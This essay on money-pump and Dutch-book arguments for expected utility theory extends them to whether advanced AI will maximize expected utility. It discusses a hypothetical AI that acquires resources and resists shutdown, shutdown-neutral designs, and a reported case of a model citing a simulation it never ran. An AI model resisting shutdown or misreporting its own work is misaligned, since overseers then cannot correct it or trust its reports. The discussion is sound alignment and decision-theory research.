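*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) proposes a rule for people with cyclic preferences that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. Under this rule, a person avoids, if possible, any option that could lead, through rationally permitted choices, to a result they would reject in a direct choice among everything available. In a direct choice among A, A−, B and C, the drinker would reject A−, because A is better than A− and better than everything A− is better than. So they refuse to pay the penny, take B at the second offer, and lose no money.

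Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing the first offer is irrational. Ahmed responds that even so, the self-regulating drinker isn't exploited. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the question is whether rationality permits cyclic preferences. But the last step of the proof assumes that someone who prefers A− to B and can now get only one of them must choose A−. A self-regulating drinker also compares A− with A, so this assumption doesn't hold under Ahmed's rule.

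Gustafsson's other answer, a pump designed for people who self-regulate, doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the drinker has a ticket that gives them A, B or C, each with a chance of one third. The seller first offers to let them keep the ticket for a penny, with no further offers. If they refuse, they find out which cup they have won, and the seller offers to swap it for the one they like better (C for A, A for B, or B for C) for two pence. They would accept any of these swaps. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them a one-third chance of each cup for two pence, while accepting it gives them the same chances for a penny. In a direct choice, they would choose the free ticket over either result. But self-regulation only requires people to avoid such results where they can, and the drinker can't avoid them here, so they pay the penny.

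### Sticking to a plan

The drinker could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that resolution. The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choice" for sticking to an earlier plan even when one's present preferences among the remaining options favour departing from it. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the drinker must keep A despite preferring C.

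In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) reads McClennen as treating the plan as a reasonable compromise between a person's earlier and later selves that benefits all of them. This reading fits the Upfront Money Pump well. The drinker's preferences never change, so at every stage they prefer A, which they get by following the plan, to A−, which they would get without it.

Gustafsson replies that this comparison is a good reason to adopt the plan but no reason to follow it at the third offer. At that point the alternative to A is C, and the drinker prefers C. If their preferences already take account of everything they care about, choosing A goes against their own judgement.

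McClennen's idea can be developed in other ways, and Gustafsson objects to each. One is that adopting the plan changes the drinker's preferences so that they no longer want C. The drinker then escapes the pump only by giving up their cyclic preferences, and the argument's conclusion was that they should. Another is that adopting the plan makes the drinker unable to accept later offers, as Odysseus was unable to steer for the Sirens once his crew had tied him to the mast. This adds an option that the original problem doesn't contain, and the drinker could still be pumped in a case where binding themselves wasn't worthwhile.

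The economist Mark Machina defends a version in which the options a person has already passed up can rationally affect what they now want. In one example, a mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to either child, but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, though she was indifferent before the toss. Machina concludes that the earlier part of the decision still matters. Gustafsson says that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes, and we don't need past options to explain her preference. But Gustafsson thinks that a plan the drinker made earlier is no reason to want A at the third offer.

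These disputes are mostly about what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether an option is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from the present point. Under this premise, the drinker at the third offer must ignore both the plan and the penny they avoided paying. Without it, they might be able to keep A and remain rational. The premise is attractive because chasing past losses is usually a mistake. But McClennen and Machina reject it for reasons independent of any wish to avoid money pumps, and a person who would gain at every stage from following a plan has some reason to take plans seriously.

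### Deciding one thing at a time

More generally, Rabinowicz finds that the victim decides on each offer separately in every Dutch book and money pump that *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* examines. Someone who can do arithmetic, prefers more money to less, and makes a single decision about the whole package will never choose a sure loss. In the Upfront Money Pump, such a person would choose once among A, A−, B and C. The cycle might leave them unsure what to pick, but they would have no reason to pick A− when A is available.

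According to Rabinowicz, the arguments therefore support only conditional advice. People who will make their decisions piecemeal should have coherent credences and acyclic preferences, because these protect them from the losses that deciding piecemeal can bring. Resolute choice is a limited form of deciding on the whole package at once, since the resolute person can still depart from the plan but doesn't.

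This makes arguments about losses over time stronger than arguments about bets at a single time, the reverse of Christensen's ranking. A person can easily add up three bets offered together, but deciding today about every offer that will arrive this year is much harder, and some people won't have the self-control to carry out the decision. Rabinowicz also separates the advice from the question of what rationality requires. He holds in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that transitivity and the probability axioms have a strong claim to be rational requirements and Reflection has none, but that a pump or a Dutch book cannot establish such a requirement by itself.

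Gustafsson needs more than this conditional advice. The drinker faces offers in sequence and cannot make later choices in advance, but Gustafsson assumes that a rational person in this position would still be safe from exploitation.

### Incomplete preferences

A person with incomplete preferences leaves some pair of options unranked. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, someone has to choose between caring for their mother and fighting for their country. They may prefer neither option but also not think the two are equally good. A small sum of money would settle a choice between equally good options, but it might make no difference here. Let A and B be two such options, and let A− be A with a dollar less. The person prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either.

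The simplest money pump for someone with incomplete preferences has two steps. They start with A and can swap it for B. If they do, they can then swap B for A−, which is A minus a dollar. They don't prefer A to B, or B to A−, so it seems they may make each swap. If they make both, they lose a dollar. But nothing in their preferences forces them to make the second swap, and if they keep B, they have only exchanged one good for another.

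To get from a possible loss to irrationality, Gustafsson adds several principles:

1. Knowingly making both swaps is irrational as a sequence.
2. If a sequence is irrational and the person's credences and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, swapping B for A− is not the irrational choice, because A is no longer available and the person doesn't prefer B.
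4. So swapping A for B is the irrational choice. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact do later, so this swap is irrational even if they go on to keep B.

This rule of precaution actually saves the person from the two-step pump, since they now keep A. Gustafsson then uses the same rule to build a pump that does force a loss. The person has A and faces up to four offers, and again accepting any offer ends the series:

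- First: pay $1 to keep A.
- Second: pay $2 to keep A.
- Third: swap A for B.
- Fourth: swap A for B and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the person might accept or refuse, because they do not rank A against B less $1. At the third offer, refusing could leave them with B less $1, which is worse than B, and could not get them anything they prefer to B. Precaution therefore requires them to take B. At the second offer, they are choosing between A less $2 and B, which are also unranked, so again they might accept or refuse. At the first offer, refusing could leave them with A less $2 and could not get them anything they prefer to A less $1. So they pay the dollar, though they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

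This pump needs a further principle, that if someone has a gap in their preferences between two options, and the gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. A critic could reject this principle, but the principles behind the rule of precaution are easier to dispute.

Rabinowicz offers a possible counterexample to the second principle. Suppose the person is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A above A−, and the other with A above A− above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−. But both rankings put A above A−, so making both swaps is a mistake. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the sequence never gives the person a reason to stop at any particular moment.

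Gustafsson's rule of precaution makes it irrational to swap A for B even if the person always breaks ties in favour of what they already have and is certain that they would keep B. This certainty makes no difference because the argument makes no assumptions about the person's credences. Many people would find this hard to accept, since the danger that the rule guards against isn't present.

The most important objection is again to separability. Suppose the person follows any plan they have adopted unless they prefer to depart from it. If they planned to swap A for B and keep B, they will refuse A−, and doing so goes against none of their preferences. This is much less demanding than the resolution the coffee drinker needs, which requires turning down something they want more. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required people to stick to plans in this way, it would block the argument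 for completeness, but replies that a person who no longer has access to A, and doesn't prefer B to A−, has no reason to refuse A−. In an online exchange with a critic, Gustafsson adds that the person may remember that they could have kept A, but that this should no longer concern them.

Someone with incomplete preferences can lose a dollar through steps that each look harmless if they ignore an option they had earlier. They can avoid the loss by taking that option into account, without acting against any of their preferences. This makes the case against incomplete preferences much weaker than the case against cyclic ones.

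### The rest of expected utility theory

Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, three of the four axioms. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both.

Ruling out cycles isn't enough to establish transitivity. A drinker who cares only about taste may find one lump of sugar as good as two, and two as good as three, but prefer three to one. Gustafsson adds tiny costs that turn these ties into preferences and produce a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. If a tie survives the tiny cost, Gustafsson treats it like a preferential gap and uses the four-offer pump.

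Some violations of independence are common. Many people would choose $1 million for certain over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but would choose a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option. Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket that gives them a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. A seller offers to make no further offers if they pay $1. If they refuse and reach the coin toss, the seller will offer them $1 million in its place, and they know they will accept. Refusing therefore gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the ticket minus $1. They pay the dollar, although they could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

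Neither this pump nor the one against cycles requires completeness, so both still work if the argument for completeness fails. But this pump works only against people whose preference reverses when the extra chance is mixed in. Expected utility theory needs a stronger version of independence, which also rules out a preference turning into indifference, and the argument for that version does require completeness and transitivity.

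For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Consider someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. If they have two bars and a minute risk of death, they will pay the same fixed sum to remove the risk however small it is. A seller can therefore collect the money while almost never giving anything in return. But the seller does occasionally have to save a life, so this is not a sure loss, and Gustafsson needs a separate principle against coming arbitrarily close to one. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could keep for free. No money pump could fully justify continuity, because some preferences violate it, satisfy the other three axioms, and cannot lead anyone into a sure loss.

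## Do these arguments show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Gustafsson's money pumps are about what rationality requires of a person, but they can also support a prediction about AI. A system that violates the axioms of expected utility theory would sometimes accept pointless losses. Capable systems presumably avoid such losses, so they should end up satisfying the axioms.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed an early version of the argument in 2007. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who spends a lot on taxi fares because they have cyclic preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland. The best-known version is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He describes someone who pays a penny for a series of trades that leaves them with the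 slice of pizza they started with. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better by the agent's own preferences, whatever happens.

The coherence argument, as people now call it, goes roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
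3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

The words "as if" mean that the system need not contain a list of utilities or do any sums with them.

The conclusion that advanced AI will maximize expected utility seemed important because a maximizer might be dangerous. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of a system that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, with no limit on where, when or how many. More resources would help it win more games, and shutdown would stop it winning any. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, though nobody gave it either goal. If all advanced AI had to be like this, capability alone would be enough to make it dangerous.

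### The missing theorem

Writers on AI often present the first premise as a theorem, or as a conclusion shared by several theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports it, and examined the ones usually cited.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the first premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | Preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | A link between breaking the axioms and dominated strategies |
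| Savage's | A similar result that also derives the probabilities from preferences | The same link |
| Cox's | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | The same link, and some constraint on preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent credences allow a sure loss | Some constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

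The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. It concerns policies that specify what an agent does after each possible observation, and it connects dominated policies with expected utility. But it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, so it can't show that such agents will pursue dominated strategies.

In the online discussion that followed, one commenter offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. It assumes that, for any two states of the world, an agent would pay a definite sum to move from the first to the second. If no series of moves that returns to its starting state makes the agent pay money overall, the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that an agent can avoid cycles and still fail to maximize expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that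 the theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

By the end they agreed about the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made an error or had merely left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into English. The commenter also thought that coherence theorems can't establish a danger from AI by themselves, because that also requires an argument that AI will have goals.

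### A policy for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments need substantive premises about choice, and Thornley doubts that advanced AI would conform to them. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump for incomplete preferences, an agent with this policy that has traded A for B will then refuse A−, which is A minus a dollar.

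Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, which it would not have done if it preferred A to both. Now suppose it prefers A to B, so the policy rules out B and leaves C. If it also preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would prefer A to C, and it would not have turned down A. So it doesn't prefer B to C, and it can choose C without going against any preference.

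The policy also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer money pump. In that pump, the person pays one dollar because refusing might lead them to pay two, but an agent that follows the policy will never pay two dollars after refusing to pay one.

Gustafsson's answer to resolute choice is that an option someone no longer has gives them no reason to refuse A−. This may have some force as a claim about rationality, but it gives little support to a prediction about AI. A system could follow the policy whether or not Gustafsson would consider its reasons good, and the policy protects it without making it worse off by its own preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, but doesn't defend this in detail, and Thornley has the better case so far.

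Thornley is interested in incomplete preferences partly because they might keep an agent from resisting or causing its own shutdown. An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers shutdown has a reason to cause it. Making the agent indifferent is fragile, because any small advantage to one option would make the agent prefer it. If the agent instead doesn't rank the two options, it can still lack a preference after one improves slightly. An agent that doesn't rank earlier shutdown against later shutdown might therefore have no preference for accepting even a small loss to change the timing. This design would not last if all capable agents ended up with complete preferences.

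### Can any behaviour count as maximizing utility?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility, we can infer nothing from this about what it will do.

A creature that just lies on the ground and twitches maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to its doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Bales gives a similar example with trades. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades look like a money pump, but the agent may have gotten what it wanted each time, because it may have preferred bananas to apples at the first trade, carrots to bananas at the second, and apples to carrots at the third.

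Gustafsson limits such redescriptions by appealing to what it is reasonable to care about. That doesn't help with AI systems, because nothing guarantees that they will care only about reasonable things. So the conclusion of the coherence argument is compatible with any behaviour, including behaviour that no one would call goal-directed or dangerous.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that this shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, and that coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

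Grace also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. Suppose an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

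Designers may also fix the program because they don't want to waste money either, or more coherent programs may outcompete it.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that trades red balls for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, rather than develop a taste for a particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it will waste less and get more of what it already wanted. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

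This is a good reply to the claim that we can infer nothing from coherence. But it relies heavily on the assumption that the system already has something like preferences about ordinary things, such as money. Bales similarly concludes that the argument is informative only once we know something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. We might learn this by studying current training methods, or by arguing that simple utility functions are more likely. But Bales points out that we may then learn more from what we know about the system's goals than from the expected utility model.

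### Would a capable system stop being exploitable?

The second premise is that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies. The case for it is that developers, driven by market competition, and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI more competent, and exploitable preferences look like a form of incompetence.

Bales doubts that this work would remove every exploitable preference. Companies face strong competition too, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when each member's preferences are transitive. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for them.

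To exploit an AI system's cyclic preferences, someone would have to know about them, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. That person could often use fraud, force or better information instead, and maximizing expected utility doesn't protect against those. Making a system fully coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on its other abilities, and maximizing expected utility exactly can require more computation than is possible.

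A system with cyclic preferences would see a drawback to changing them in a successor it designs. Suppose it prefers C to A as part of a cycle, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

Bales also rejects the first premise, because no money pump fully supports continuity. This problem seems less serious, since a modeller could drop continuity or assume it as a simplification. Bales still expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to push AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations and in those where exploitation is a real risk. Bales recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

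### Dutch books against language models

Researchers can check some of this with large language models, which assign probabilities to possible next words and then either pick the most likely one or draw one at random. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that this procedure guarantees incoherence.

Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model spreads its probability over three sets of answers about how likely they are.

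| Set of answers | Model's probability for this set | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each set is coherent. But if someone asks the three questions separately and the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because the second and third sets both have 30% for the last figure. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it pays $70 for the bets on A and B, sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three sets to get coherent answers of 21%, 25% and 46%.

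Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 to each of B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. When asked about each pair separately, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6.

Goldstein's examples work, but "never" is too strong. They assume that the model's word probabilities reflect a consistent view of the propositions involved, and that this view is uncertain enough, as in the example about likelihoods, where no single set of answers has a probability above one half. Goldstein argues that training on varied text keeps models uncertain in this way. But a model that works through a calculation before it answers could become nearly certain of the result. Goldstein also allows that a model can avoid the problem within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers and make later ones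 consistent with them.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this difference. They took questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark and built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- An event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. A film is at least as likely to score 90% or more with critics as it is to score 95% or more.
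- Probabilities should add up correctly, so that a complete list of exclusive outcomes sums to 1.

The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, that share fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

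Separate conversations with a model are a little like Christensen's married couple, whose disagreement about the weather costs them money without making either of them irrational. A company that let many copies of a model bet from one account would still bear the loss. Goldstein suggests that humans might use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI. The results within one conversation make this look less promising, at least against a system that remembers its earlier choices.

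Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise probabilities in response to evidence. In one problem about fictional proteins, the correct probability for the leading hypothesis was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it answered immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. In a harder problem without an exact formula, Gemini gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261, after reporting results from a simulation it had not run. When the researchers let it run code, it gave 0.266.

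These improvements fit the idea that more capable systems will have more coherent beliefs. The experiments didn't test for complete or transitive preferences, so they don't show whether more capable systems will have them.

### How much incoherence costs

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a bookie could win by betting against a model whose predictions are inconsistent over time. It studies statistical prediction models, not chatbots. The paper calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average, under the model's own probabilities, of its predictions after seeing more data, which is close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle.

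Let *D* be the largest gap between the probabilities that the current prediction and that average give to any one event (their total variation distance). The largest share of the model's wealth that a diachronic Dutch book can extract is *D*/(1 + *D*). If *D* is 0.25, this is 20%.

For example, suppose a model with $100 gives an event probability 0.75 now but expects to give it 0.5 on average later.

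1. The bookie sells the model a bet that pays $80 if the event happens, for $60.
2. The bookie also pays the model $40 for a promise to hand over whatever the $80 bet is worth to the model later. The model now has $80.
3. Later, the model pays what it promised and sells the bet back for the same amount.

The model ends with $80 whatever happens. The bookie can't use larger bets because Reason and colleagues require the model to always have enough money to cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. After the first two trades, it has $80 and could owe up to $80. Without a limit like this, the bookie could increase the loss by raising the stakes.

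Most prediction models are never used for betting, so the researchers also looked at the more ordinary decision of what data to collect next. Two standard formulas measure how much new data should reduce a model's uncertainty. One starts from the model's current prediction, and the other starts from the average of its expected later predictions. For a coherent model, the two formulas are equivalent.

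Across 1,000 simulated environments, the formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models used them. The first formula gave worse results on average for all eight models. An exact Bayesian model never had the problem. In a separate test with a simple regression model, the first formula did worse than choosing data at random, while the second did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating.

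But the degree of incoherence didn't predict how much a disagreement would increase a model's prediction error. That depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet a disagreement increased prediction error nearly nine times as much for one as for the other.

Accurate models can also be quite incoherent. On seven of eight real datasets, the most accurate predictor was a version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. On all five classification datasets, it was at least ten times as incoherent, by the researchers' measure, as a method that was usually less accurate. Developers who select models for accuracy may therefore keep some that a bookie could exploit.
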